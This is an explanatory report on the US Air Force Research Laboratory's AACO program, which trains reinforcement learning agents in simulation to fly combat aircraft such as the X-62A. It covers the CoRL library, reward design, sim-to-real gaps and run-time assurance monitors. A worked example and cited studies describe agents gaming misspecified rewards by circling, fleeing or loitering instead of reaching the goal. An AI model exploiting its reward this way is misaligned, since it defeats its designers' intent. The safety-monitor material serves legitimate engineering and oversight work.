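# The Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Air Combat Operations program and its AI agents on the X-62A

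## What are AACO and ACT3, and what were they set up to do?

Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO) is a program of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the main research and development center of the US Department of the Air Force. AACO's engineers train AI agents to fly combat aircraft. Each agent is software that takes measurements of the aircraft and its surroundings and returns flight commands. According to AFRL, AACO's agents flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the Air Force Test Pilot School, in December 2022. The test campaign was shared with a dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. AFRL says the agents also flew an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, for three hours in July 2023.

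AACO came out of the Autonomy Capability Team 3 (ACT3), a small AI group within the laboratory, and inherited much of the group's character.

### The Autonomy Capability Team

ACT3 grew out of an "Autonomy Capability Team" proposed in the second volume of *Autonomous Horizons*, an Air Force strategy document on how people and machines might work together. The team was meant to bring AI to the service's problems. After the first volume was published in June 2015, the Air Force's chief scientist, Greg Zacharias, wanted a second on the machine's side of the partnership and asked Steven K. Rogers to co-author it. Rogers had spent 20 years in the military, 12 of them as a professor at the Air Force Institute of Technology, and a decade in business, where he co-founded a company that used AI to detect breast cancer. Heck explains in *AFRL senior autonomy scientist receives presidential civilian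 award* that the 3 is a theatrical joke, because a play resolves its conflict in the third act.

The team existed before the book came out in March 2019. In 2018 the secretary of the Air Force and the chief of staff signed an endorsement of the ACT3 model after a briefing from Rogers. The U.S. Air Force's *Record number attend 13th annual Dayton Defense Wright Dialogue with Industry*, a photograph caption from July 17 of that year, describes Rogers as leading the "newly initiated" team. Mid-2018 is therefore a fair founding date.

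Rogers's model had five parts. The first, and the most important for AACO, was to build a strong AI team inside the government instead of contracting the research out. The others were to run pilot projects to keep up momentum, teach the workforce and its leaders about AI, follow a written strategy, and maintain good communication between organizations. AACO followed the first part closely. According to AFRL, the program's manager, Terry Wilson, told an autonomy summit in November 2022 that its simulation, training and evaluation frameworks were "100% government-owned". That ownership should let the Air Force retrain or re-test an agent without asking a vendor for permission.

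AFRL describes ACT3 as an "AI Special Operations" organization, a figure of speech for a small, hand-picked team. The laboratory's commander commissioned ACT3, whose stated aim is to "Operationalize AI at Scale", which means getting AI out of research and into use in the Air Force and the Space Force. AFRL contrasts ACT3's "start-up" business model with the laboratory's traditional technical directorates, the large standing departments that each cover a field such as sensors or munitions.

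Much of this language is promotional, but the team had at least one practical privilege. In an early report on the team, Dayton Daily News' *Artificial Intelligence will transform warfare, AFRL scientist says*, Rogers said he could pull in any government or contractor employee in the agency. Formally, the team was still part of the old structure. Aviation Week's *AFRL Opens New Office To Focus On AI-Piloted Aircraft Problems* placed it in the Sensors Directorate, where Rogers also held a post.

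ACT3 was a small team. It had more than 30 researchers, according to the Dayton paper, split between Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio and a second AFRL site in Rome, New York. By January 2024 it had more than 60, according to AFRL's *Matthew T. Muha*, the official biography of the team's director. They made up about half a percent of AFRL's workforce of more than 11,500, and they also had a lot of work besides air combat.

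Some of them built a software platform, the Air and Space Force Cognitive Engine (ASCE). ASCE is a suite of tools for developing AI that has no license fees and runs on a single laptop or a cluster. It packages and delivers data, gives users an interactive place to write and run experiments, and manages the graphics processors used for training. It is meant to save each project the work of setting all this up itself. AFRL's list of jobs that might benefit includes civilian hiring, aircraft damage inspection, and "automated air combat operations". The list shows that the laboratory had air combat in mind for the platform, but it is weaker evidence that AACO trained its agents on it.

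ACT3 was still active in 2026. In July, AFRL (2026) announced that the team had trained a neural network that controlled a small satellite's orientation in orbit without human intervention. The team trained the network in simulation and tested it on the ground before flight, as AACO had done for aircraft. The announcement identifies Rogers as AFRL's senior scientist for AI-enabled autonomy, and the National Academies' *Roundtable for the Department of the Air Force's Research Institute* says he founded ACT3 and provides its technical leadership. Matthew Muha, an engineer and Air Force Reserve colonel, became director in August 2022, responsible for day-to-day management. His biography is current only to January 2024, so he may no longer have been director in 2026.

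ACT3's place in the laboratory has also become less clear. In April 2026 AFRL (2026) announced its biggest reorganization in nearly 30 years, which folded the Sensors Directorate into a new Information and Spectrum Warfare Directorate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL Restructures amid Pentagon’s Innovation Reform Effort* adds that the laboratory cut no staff and closed no sites. Neither account mentions ACT3. It may have moved with its parent directorate, and three months later AFRL was still describing it as it had before, including its start-up model.

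### What AACO was for

Wilson ran AACO while serving as ACT3's director of AI technology development and transition. AFRL identified Wilson as AACO program manager in August 2023. An Airman Magazine photo caption dated March 1, 2024 uses the same title, but that date may be wrong because the image's file number points to 2022.

The program drew on several other government bodies. The Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, had the X-62A. The Strategic Development Planning and Experimentation office, part of AFRL, was a partner in test flying the XQ-58A. The program also drew on the Air Force Institute of Technology, the service's graduate school, and Kessel Run, its in-house software development unit. DARPA was another partner, and it ran its own program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), on the X-62A. At the 2022 summit, AFRL also mentioned contractor support but did not name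 a company.

AFRL stated AACO's goal in two ways within about a month, one more ambitious than the other. After the December 2022 flights, it said the aim was to develop and fly an AI-driven autopilot that could perform "aviate and navigate functions" along with more advanced behaviors, such as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance and combat beyond visual range. Pilots learn to put aviating, which means keeping the aircraft flying and under control, ahead of navigating, which means getting it where it should be.

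At the November summit, Wilson had set a much higher goal. The autopilot was to handle reconnaissance, fights beyond visual range, and "multiship/multirole" operations, in which several aircraft work together on different tasks. It was to do all this at least as well as weapons school graduates.

The US Air Force Weapons School, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, trains experienced instructors in advanced tactics for about half a year. They are chosen from their squadrons and return as weapons officers, who teach the other instructors and advise the commander on how to fight. Wilson was therefore proposing that an agent match the experts whom good fighter pilots go to for advice. AFRL's account of the summit gives no test or score for judging when an agent had done so. It is also not entirely clear what matching them would mean, because much of a weapons officer's value lies in planning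 missions with dozens of aircraft and explaining afterwards what went wrong, and an autopilot that wins engagements does neither. Wilson probably meant that the agent should fly and fight as well as such a pilot would in the same cockpit, which is still a very demanding standard. The agents of December 2022 were flying one-on-one against a simulated opponent.

AACO set such ambitious goals because it was meant to serve a new class of aircraft. Wilson said "the bottom line" was to deliver capabilities for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the Air Force plans to send into combat alongside crewed fighters. Of the department's official priorities, the Operational Imperatives, AACO focused mainly on the fourth, which covered the next generation of fighters and these uncrewed jets.

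Aircraft were flying this way by October 2026. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, describes an F-22 pilot acting as an airborne "quarterback" and giving high-level directives to a Collaborative Combat Aircraft made by Anduril. A pilot busy with their own fighter can't also fly a second aircraft by remote control, but they can tell it what they want done. Software aboard the second aircraft then has to turn those directives into headings, speeds and turns, which is the job AACO's autopilot was meant to learn.

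### Agents and reinforcement learning

An AACO agent makes more of the decisions in flight than an ordinary autopilot, which holds a heading and altitude that someone else has chosen. Many times during a flight, the agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers such as airspeed, altitude, bank angle and the estimated position of an opponent, and returns an action, such as a command to turn or climb. The aircraft responds, the situation changes, and the agent gets a new observation.

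AACO used a combination of rule-based agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning, according to Wilson. Engineers write a rule-based agent's rules by hand, for example to make it turn a certain way when the opponent is within a certain distance. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The agent starts with no useful skills and flies in simulation, and after each step it receives a reward, a number that engineers have defined to be high when things go well. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃, …, training adjusts the agent to maximize the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a little below 1 so that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. In "deep" reinforcement learning, training adjusts a neural network.

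The engineers define what counts as winning but never tell the agent how to win. If they define it carelessly, the agent will learn something they didn't want. For example, if the only reward is for staying far from the opponent, an agent that flies straight home will score very well.

Wilson traced the current enthusiasm for deep reinforcement learning to a British company's system that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. A Go program can practice on the real game, but an air combat agent can't learn by trial and error in real fighters because it would crash too many of them. Nearly all of its experience therefore has to come from simulation, and any error in the simulation becomes part of what it learns.

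Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) note in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that networks trained this way for control are usually simple, with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each. Such a network has at most about a million adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a large language model, and can run on an embedded computer. Once trained, it typically stops learning and always produces the same action for the same observation. The paper is about spacecraft, and AACO's networks may differ, but the small size explains how such an agent can fit aboard a jet.

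### Fighting beyond visual range

Air forces divide air-to-air combat by distance. ACE focused on combat within visual range (WVR), where pilots can see each other and dogfight. AACO focused on combat beyond visual range (BVR), where the opponent appears as a track on a display, built from radar and other sensor data, and the weapon is a missile that may fly for a minute or more.

In a dogfight with an opponent a kilometer away, turning in a slightly tighter circle can decide the outcome. An F-16 flying at 250 meters per second and pulling nine times the force of gravity turns in a circle about 1.4 kilometers across and completes it in about 18 seconds. An opponent 60 kilometers away would barely notice the same turn, because moving 1.4 kilometers sideways is a shift of little more than one degree at that distance.

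A fight at 60 kilometers depends on when each side shoots and which way it is pointing. Suppose two aircraft are flying straight at each other at 300 meters per second each, and one fires a missile that averages 900. If the target keeps coming, it and the missile close at 1,200 meters per second and meet after 50 seconds, when the missile has covered 45 kilometers. If the target turns and runs at the moment of launch, they close at only 600 meters per second, and the missile has to fly for 100 seconds and cover 90 kilometers, twice as far. The difference is larger for real missiles, which slow down after they burn out. Firing early therefore gives the opponent an easy escape, but waiting for a better shot takes the pilot deeper into the range of the opponent's missiles.

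Sensing makes the choice harder. A fighter's radar typically looks forward, so turning away, the safest move, also loses sight of the opponent. Many long-range missiles need updates from the aircraft that fired them until their own seekers find the target, so the shooter must keep pointing roughly toward the threat for a while after launch. The opponent can also turn side-on, which makes it harder for some radars to distinguish the moving aircraft from the ground behind it. Throughout, the agent acts on an estimate of the opponent's position that may be old or wrong.

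The long wait between firing and impact also makes reinforcement learning harder. Suppose an agent acts ten times a second and its missile takes 50 seconds to arrive. The reward for a good shot comes 500 steps after the decision to fire. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a common setting, that reward is worth less than one percent of its full value at the moment of firing, so it does very little to reinforce the shot. Engineers can raise γ or add smaller rewards for reaching a good position, but the smaller rewards again require them to guess what a good position is. Dogfighting agents have a shorter wait because the effects of a bad turn usually show within seconds.

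Dogfighting is also where AI pilots have advanced furthest. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights by AI-enabled systems as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

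## How were the AACO agents trained?

AACO trained its agents in simulation, on high-performance computers, before any of them flew an aircraft. The fullest public description is Wilson's talk at the November 2022 summit, which AFRL summarized. The team was using "digital twins", which are simulations of a particular aircraft, to prepare its mix of rule-based and trained agents for flight. The summary doesn't explain which kind did which job. King reports in *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing* that the agents aboard a later flight, of the XQ-58A in August 2023, used neural networks and were trained with deep reinforcement learning.

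Wilson said this takes millions of hours of simulated practice. A single aircraft would need 114 years of nonstop flight to log one million hours, but a simulation can run many copies at once, faster than real time. For example, 1,000 copies running at ten times real speed would log a million hours in about four days. AFRL hasn't published how many copies AACO ran or at what speed.

The agents could also fight people. AACO's "live, virtual and constructive" setup connects real aircraft (live), simulators flown by people (virtual) and aircraft that exist only in software (constructive), so the same agent could fly a real jet or face a human pilot in a ground simulator. Fighting people is a useful check because an agent that has fought only software may have a weakness that its opponents never exploited. AFRL's summary gives no results from these fights.

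### The simulation

According to Wilson, one major hurdle was connecting the training software to a simulation with several reliable aircraft and sensor models. The team chose the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling (AFSIM), a government-owned simulation of aircraft, sensors and weapons. An AFRL photo caption confirms that the XQ-58A's agents accumulated their millions of training hours in AFSIM.

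Most AFSIM users are analysts who compare weapon concepts and tactics. DSIAC (2023), a Defense Department information center, explains that they write scenarios in plain text and extend the program with plug-ins. Recent versions also connect to Python, the usual language of machine learning, so an external training program can run AFSIM.

AFSIM can limit what a simulated aircraft knows, which matters for combat beyond visual range. According to AFRL's *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022), a short handout, the software models what each aircraft perceives and includes algorithms that track targets and combine readings from several sensors. An agent can therefore practice with the uncertainty it would face in a real fight. AFRL hasn't said how many of these features AACO used.

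AFSIM is free to US government agencies and eligible defense contractors but unavailable to the public, so an outsider could not repeat AACO's training even with the agents' code. AFRL was still investing in AFSIM in February 2025, when it invited bids in *Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling for the Greater Enterprise* (2025) to mature the software and expand its use.

Wilson said the AACO team was moving from AFSIM to other simulation environments for live flights. Each move could have required rewriting the agent's connections to its environment, and ACT3 had written software to avoid that.

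### One time step in CoRL

The software is the Core Reinforcement Learning library (CoRL), which ACT3 first released to the public in 2022 and which offers the best public view of how the team works. *CoRL* (Merrick, Heiner and colleagues, 2023) describes the library's design and, in a footnote, identifies Benjamin Heiner as AACO's "Behavior Development Lead". The library's documentation, AFRL's *ACT3 RL Core*, lists Wilson and Heiner among the contributors, along with a "Training Team" from the companies Toyon, STR and Shield AI. The download page, AFRL's *CoRL*, lists the article on Wilson's summit talk among its related publications. The agents that flew were very likely trained with CoRL, though AFRL doesn't state this outright.

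CoRL does not do the learning itself. It sets up the task and passes the results to a separate program, which adjusts the neural network. Engineers describe the task in configuration files, and each time step then runs in this order:

1. The agent chooses an action. A "glue", a small piece of connecting code, passes the action to a controller, such as a throttle, on the agent's platform. A platform is any object that the agent can measure or move, in this case an aircraft.
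2. The simulator applies the commands and advances the world by one step.
3. The platform's sensors read the new state. If a reading is missing or garbled, the sensor repeats its last good value.
4. Other glues turn the readings into the agent's next observation. Engineers can stack them: one glue reads the aircraft's position, a second subtracts the position of a waypoint, and a third computes the distance from the difference.
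5. "Dones" test whether the episode, a single practice run, should end. A done that finds its condition met also labels the outcome as a win, partial win, draw, partial loss or loss.
6. Reward components each produce a number, and CoRL adds them up.

The reward for one step is r = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where each c is the output of one component. CoRL records the components separately, so engineers can see which ones the agent is earning.

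CoRL evaluates dones before rewards because some rewards depend on the outcome. A component that gives ten points for a win only has to read the label. If rewards ran first, that component would need its own test for winning, which could give a different result from the done's test. For similar reasons, CoRL has a shared store of values, so a done and a reward can use the same target distance.

CoRL can randomly vary the starting conditions of each episode, which researchers call domain randomization. Engineers give CoRL a distribution for a starting value, for example any heading between 80 and 100 degrees with equal probability, and CoRL draws a new value for each episode. It can also change the distribution after each round of training. The documentation suggests making a goal harder as the agent's win rate rises, or widening the bounds once the agent has begun to learn. Researchers call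 this gradual increase in difficulty curriculum learning.

### A worked example

The following task is an illustration, not AACO's own configuration. An aircraft flies level at 200 meters per second inside a square of airspace 20 kilometers on a side. Once a second, the agent chooses how hard to turn, up to three times the force of gravity. The aircraft starts 10 kilometers west of the waypoint, which is 2 kilometers inside the eastern boundary.

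Coming within 500 meters of the waypoint is a win, leaving the square is a loss, and reaching 300 seconds is a draw. The reward has four components:

| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| Progress | +1 for each kilometer closer to the waypoint, −1 for each kilometer farther away |
| Time | −0.01 per step |
| Win | +10 |
| Loss | −10 |

Flying straight at the waypoint wins on step 48, when the aircraft has covered 9.6 kilometers. Before discounting, the agent earns 9.6 for progress, loses 0.48 for time and gets 10 for the win, a total of 19.12. If it misses the waypoint slightly and carries on across the boundary, it scores about −3. To avoid that, it has to plan ahead, because its tightest turn has a radius of 1.44 kilometers, which leaves it less than three seconds after passing the waypoint to start turning back.

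An engineer would probably begin with easy starts, in which the aircraft is a few kilometers from the waypoint and pointed at it, and widen them to any position and heading as the agent improves.

Small changes to the reward can keep the agent from learning to reach the waypoint. If the engineer replaces the progress component with one point for every step spent within 2 kilometers of the waypoint, flying straight in earns about 18.5 points, but circling at 1.4 kilometers until time runs out earns more than 250. The agent will learn to circle and never arrive. Discounting doesn't help much. With γ at 0.99, circling is worth about 92 points at the moment of arrival, and finishing is worth about 18.

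Or suppose the engineer keeps the original reward but raises the time penalty to 0.1 per step to hurry the agent along. Early in training the agent rarely finds the waypoint, and it loses 30 points if it wanders for 300 seconds. If it starts a kilometer from the boundary, it can fly straight out and lose only about 11.5. So it learns to leave the airspace as fast as possible.

A huge penalty for leaving the square doesn't solve the problem either. If the penalty is 1,000 points and the agent still crosses the boundary by mistake on one approach in 20, trying for the waypoint scores worse than −30 on average. Loitering in the middle of the square scores −3, so the agent will stay there.

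Problems like these occur in real research. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* (2022) warns that small differences in rewards can drastically change the results of training. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Search, an Air Force test pilot, tried several rewards on a task much like this one. Search built a simulation in which an F-16 flies down a tunnel four wingspans wide and about 1.5 nautical miles long without touching the walls, which could represent the limits of an airspace. The first reward penalized distance from the center. Later versions rewarded the agent for each target it passed, and the reward grew with each target.

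Even then, the reinforcement learning agents reached the end only some of the time, while a simple hand-written controller and a neural network trained to copy an AFRL autopilot both did so reliably. *Search* concludes that engineers should choose the simplest method that works reliably. This was a single study based on about a week's work, and better-funded teams have got much further with reinforcement learning, but it suggests why AACO kept rule-based agents alongside learned ones.

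Merrick and colleagues tried CoRL on two even simpler problems. One was CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They connected CoRL to an existing version of it, then added a new observation and a new reward by editing configuration files. The other was docking in one dimension, where a spacecraft moves along a line and its acceleration is its thrust divided by its mass. For this they wrote a new simulator, platform, sensors and controller. The case studies show that the parts of CoRL work together, but they don't include scores for trained agents, and both problems are much easier than air combat.

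### From simulation to aircraft

CoRL moves an agent onto an aircraft by swapping the parts around it. The agent's configuration lists parts by name, such as a throttle sensor, and CoRL finds the version of each that matches the current simulator or platform. Engineers write one "simulator" for simulation, another for bench tests with real hardware and a third for the real aircraft, which simulates nothing and only reads the instruments and sends commands. If all three have the same parts, with the same units and limits, the agent needs no changes.

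This prevents many mundane errors, such as an agent trained in meters receiving feet, but it does not make the simulation accurate. If the real engine takes a second longer to respond than the simulated one, the throttle still has the same name and limits, but the thrust will change later than it did in training. This difference between simulated and real performance is called the sim-to-real gap. The manager of DARPA's ACE program reported "some differences compared to simulation-based results" on the X-62A, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023).

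Wilson said AACO had used many techniques to narrow the gap and had compared agents in flight and in simulation across several test events, but AFRL's summary doesn't list the techniques. Domain randomization is an obvious candidate, since CoRL supports it. Varying the engine's delay between training runs keeps the agent from relying on one exact value, though the agent may then fly more cautiously than one trained on an exact model of its engine.

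Another option is to give the agent less to control. In *BVR Sim*, an open simulation for combat beyond visual range (Sun and Tan, 2026), the agent chooses only a heading, altitude and speed and when to fire. Separate controllers, written for each type of aircraft, move the control surfaces. This makes the agent less dependent on the details of any one airframe, though it still depends on the controllers to carry out its commands.

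The design of the training task can cause unexpected behavior in flight. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports flight tests in which a small aircraft had to hit a stationary virtual target. Training episodes ended when the aircraft reached the target, so the agent had never experienced what came next. In three of six engagements in real flight, the aircraft flew through the target and then maneuvered aggressively to get it back in view. AACO engineers would likewise have to check what the aircraft does after meeting each condition that ends a training episode.

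The first flights in the same tests went badly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent was flying poorly or the camera system was failing to detect the target. When they replaced the real target with a virtual one, which didn't require the camera, the agent flew much as it had in simulation. AACO's agents also flew against simulated opponents, which made failures easier to diagnose but left the aircraft's own sensors largely untested.

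### What AFRL hasn't published, and what others have

AFRL hasn't published the network designs, rewards or scores of the agents that flew. It also hasn't said which learning algorithm it used, or whether the agents trained against scripted opponents, copies of themselves or both. There is no public account of how AACO dealt with the long delay between a missile shot and its reward.

Secrecy about weapons probably explains much of this, since spacecraft research using the same library, CoRL, is more open. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection using Illumination* (2023) gives the network's 11 inputs, three outputs and two hidden layers, and the discount factor of 0.99.

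Two master's theses from the Air Force Institute of Technology, which was one of AACO's partners, address the air combat problem in AFSIM. Neither abstract mentions AACO, so the theses are best read as separate work on the same problem. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to a Beyond Visual Range Air Combat Maneuvering Problem*, Taylor (2023) trained one aircraft to decide how to maneuver and when to fire in a fight against another. Taylor estimated the value of each choice with a linear function (a weighted sum of features of the situation), which is much simpler than a deep neural network. In the abstract, Taylor claims only that the approach is feasible.

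In *Proximal Policy Optimization Applied to the Beyond Visual Range Air Combat Maneuvering Problem*, Joseph (2025) moved up to two-against-two combat. The agent controlled throttle, pitch, roll and yaw directly, and learned first to fly stably, then to use its weapons, then to apply tactics. Proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, limits how far the agent's behavior can change in one update, so a single misleading batch of experience can't ruin it. Joseph reports that the agent learned to balance firing missiles against evading them. The abstract doesn't include a win rate.

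*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) lists 22 studies in its main table, of which ten deal with combat beyond visual range and six have published their code. Most rely on evenly matched fights between identical aircraft, and those with teams often assume perfect communication. Training is also slow. A Lockheed Martin team with 64 processors and eight graphics chips needed nearly a month to train its basic maneuvering policies, because simulating the flight physics took longer than updating the networks. Such long training times may explain why AACO uses high-performance computers.

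Sensing is the weakest point of the published work. Several studies of combat beyond visual range let the agent see its opponent perfectly and use radar only to lock on and guide missiles, which removes much of what makes such fights difficult. Pierron and Lahire note that the performance of military radars is usually classified, so open research can't model it faithfully. AACO may have had an advantage here, because approved AFSIM users can receive classified data. The survey finds a large gap between agents that do well in simulation and systems an air force could use, and lists better sensor models among the things needed to close it.

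## What did the AACO agents do in flight?

AACO's agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, over California's Mojave Desert. They were still unproven, but the Air Force could take that risk because the aircraft doesn't depend on the agent for its safety.

### The X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, can imitate other aircraft. Aviation Week's *X-Plane Advances New Uncrewed Combat Aircraft Design* explains that the aircraft was meant for Israel but went to AFRL in the late 1980s and became a flying simulator. Test pilots have used it since the 1990s to learn how a cargo plane or a business jet handles. It was nearly sent to the boneyard in 2001, but the Test Pilot School took it over.

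The X-62A's research computers became so outdated that Chris Cotting, the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School's director of research, compared them to "the old gumdrop iMacs". AFRL paid about $15 million for an upgrade, described in its *Modified NF-16 helps accelerate tactical autonomy development*. Calspan, an aerospace testing company, built a new VISTA Simulation System (VSS), which makes the jet handle like another aircraft. Lockheed Martin contributed the VSS's model-following algorithm and the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation (SACS), a separate computer system that hosts agents.

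The VSS holds a mathematical model of the aircraft it is imitating. When a stick or throttle command arrives, the model calculates how that aircraft would respond, and the model-following algorithm calculates how to move the X-62A's controls to produce the same motion. Suppose a certain stick movement would roll the imitated aircraft at 60 degrees per second but an F-16 at 120. The algorithm cuts the command roughly in half and then corrects any remaining error. It can't make the X-62A exceed the limits of its engine and wings.

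SACS gives the agent measurements of the aircraft's state and passes the agent's commands to the VSS, which translates them for the F-16's flight controls. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) adds that SACS includes tablet displays in both cockpits, which the crew use to manage tests.

### One test, step by step

The safety pilot sits in the back. This is an F-16 instructor with special training on the X-62A, and only three people were qualified when Breaking Defense visited in late 2022. The person in front needs only to pass a flight physical and is usually an engineer or someone overseeing the agent. A typical test runs in this order:

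1. The safety pilot takes off, flies to the assigned airspace, and sets the altitude and speed for the test.
2. The person in front loads a simulated aircraft into the VSS, and the pilot engages it. The X-62A now handles like that aircraft.
3. The person in front uses a tablet to load an agent into SACS and selects one of several prepared tests.
4. One of them presses a button, and the agent takes control.
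5. The agent flies the test, which may include virtual opponents or wingmen. In December 2022 a computer controlled all of these.

The X-62A is an F-16, but the crew still have it simulate a standard F-16 when they want to test an agent on that type of aircraft. Individual F-16s perform slightly differently, and Cotting said that imitating a standard one removes the quirks of this particular jet. The engineers can also compare the imitation with the real aircraft to see how well the VSS is working.

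An agent trained in simulation may also benefit, because the X-62A will respond much as the simulated jet did if the model in the VSS resembles the one the agent trained on. That makes the X-62A a fairly easy first test. An agent that flies it well has handled real weather and instruments, but it might still struggle in an ordinary F-16.

### The safety layers

Engineers set limits on each flight, which AFRL calls a "safety sandbox". If the aircraft breaks a limit, the VSS disengages automatically, the jet returns to its normal F-16 flight controls, and the safety pilot takes over. The pilot can also switch off the agent at any time. Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* (2022) explains that the VSS runs alongside the original flight control computer, so the F-16 controls are always available. The upgraded VSS first flew on September 20, 2022, and the early test flights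 checked that the new systems hadn't interfered with the old one.

AFRL hasn't published the limits, but they have to leave room for a recovery. If an agent put the jet into a 37-degree dive at 250 meters per second, the jet would lose 150 meters of altitude every second. If the pilot took two seconds to react and then pulled out at five times the force of gravity, the jet would lose about 300 meters before the pull and another 300 during it. To keep the jet at least 1,000 meters above the ground, the VSS would have to disengage at about 1,600 meters.

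Automatic limits catch only the problems that engineers anticipated. The pilot is there to handle the rest, such as an agent that stays within every limit but heads toward another aircraft.

Neither layer depends on the agent performing well, so engineers can change the agent without proving again that the aircraft is safe. Cotting said that putting a new control system on an aircraft can normally take years. On the X-62A it takes a few months, and later changes can happen overnight. According to AFRL, the AACO team could fly its agents, update them using the flight data, and fly the new versions within hours. Wilson called this "fly-fix-fly". Engineers can also use the parked jet as its own ground simulator to catch mistakes before takeoff.

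During the December tests, engineers switched between the AACO and ACE software aboard the jet in minutes. Updating an agent took longer. *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* (Hatch, 2023) gives a best time of 14 hours, which is probably a better guide to how long a full cycle took than "within hours".

Before the December flights, Matthew Niemiec, who led AFRL's experiments with autonomous aircraft, said that having a safety pilot would increase the rate of testing tenfold. AFRL's test counts make that plausible. Niemiec's team ran 16 live test events on three types of uncrewed jet between March 2021 and August 2022, about one a month, while the X-62A flew about a dozen times in just over a week in December. The comparison is rough, because one event may have included several flights and the X-62A didn't keep up that pace all year.

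### Run-time assurance

The safety sandbox is a simple example of run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a controller and overrides it before it does something unsafe. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe the controller as a black box, too complex to verify, and the monitor as a white box that engineers fully understand. Hobbs leads ACT3's work on safe autonomy. Hobbs and Li argue that run-time assurance is the most likely near-term way to certify neural networks for flight, because engineers can't yet prove enough about how the networks will behave.

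F-16s already use a version of this to protect human pilots. If a pilot is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It waits until a human would already have reacted, so it doesn't interfere with deliberate low flying. Hobbs and Li credit the system, which uses no machine learning, with saving 13 pilots since 2014.

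After the ground collision system has acted, the pilot can carry on flying, whereas the X-62A's sandbox shuts off the agent and ends the test. A more refined monitor changes only the commands that are dangerous. One common method uses a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the aircraft is from a limit. If h is the height above a minimum altitude, the monitor requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

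where α is a positive constant. With α at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 meters above the minimum may descend at up to 100 meters per second, but at 100 meters above it may descend at only 10. The monitor lets safe commands through and replaces an unsafe one with the closest command that satisfies the rule. The aircraft can approach the minimum but never cross it, as long as the monitor's model of the aircraft is accurate and the controls can slow the descent in time.

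*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) describes a framework for building this kind of monitor for different vehicles and limits, and demonstrates it on simulated spacecraft. Autonomy Capability Team 3 (ACT3) publishes a run-time assurance library alongside CoRL on its public code page. AFRL hasn't said whether AACO's agents flew with that library.

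Other researchers have since applied the method to the X-62A. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a neural network flew a model of the jet toward another aircraft and the monitor steered it away. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of a related system on the real jet in September 2024. The system passed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. The results are encouraging, but humans gave the commands in the flight tests, and a neural network might make mistakes that a test pilot wouldn't think to try.

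### The December 2022 flights

AFRL announced that AACO's agents had fought one-on-one against a simulated adversary beyond visual range. Wilson told Breaking Defense that the flights centered on basic aviation and navigation tasks, with some simulated fights. Both accounts can be true, but Wilson's is probably the better guide to how the agents spent their time, because official announcements tend to lead with the most impressive part.

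In these fights, the X-62A made real turns and climbs while a computer simulated its opponent. Simulating the opponent reduces realism less in a long-range fight than in a dogfight, because the pilot wouldn't see the opponent anyway. AFRL hasn't said how many fights the agents won, or whether they received the opponent's exact position or a realistically uncertain estimate.

The agents had to stay inside the boundaries of the real test airspace while maneuvering, and AFRL says they did. This result is useful because a tactic that works in unlimited simulated airspace may need more room than a test range has.

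The public accounts of the campaign give different figures:

| Source | Dates | Flights | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFRL | December 1–16 | 12 flight tests | Not given |
| Breaking Defense | December 9–16 | About 6 AACO and 8 ACE sorties | Not given |
| Lockheed Martin | December | "A series of tests" | More than 17 hours |
| Aviation Week | December | Not given | 17 hours |

The dates probably differ because AFRL's cover the whole planned test period. The team had planned to start flying on December 1 but was delayed until December 9, for reasons the base didn't explain.

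The sortie counts add up to 14, two more than the official total of 12. Both counts are approximate, and a flight that carried agents from both programs might have been counted once for each. The dates fit the official total better. Cotting said the X-62A could fly twice a day, and December 9 was a Friday, so two flights every weekday through December 16 would make exactly 12. Nobody has published a daily log that would confirm this.

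The agents were probably in control for much less than 17 hours. The 17 hours must be the total for all 12 flights, although Lockheed Martin at one point calls them a "flight". That averages about an hour and 25 minutes per flight. A later X-62A test flight lasted about an hour and a half, so the total probably includes takeoffs, landings, and the trips to and from the test area, all of which the safety pilot would have flown.

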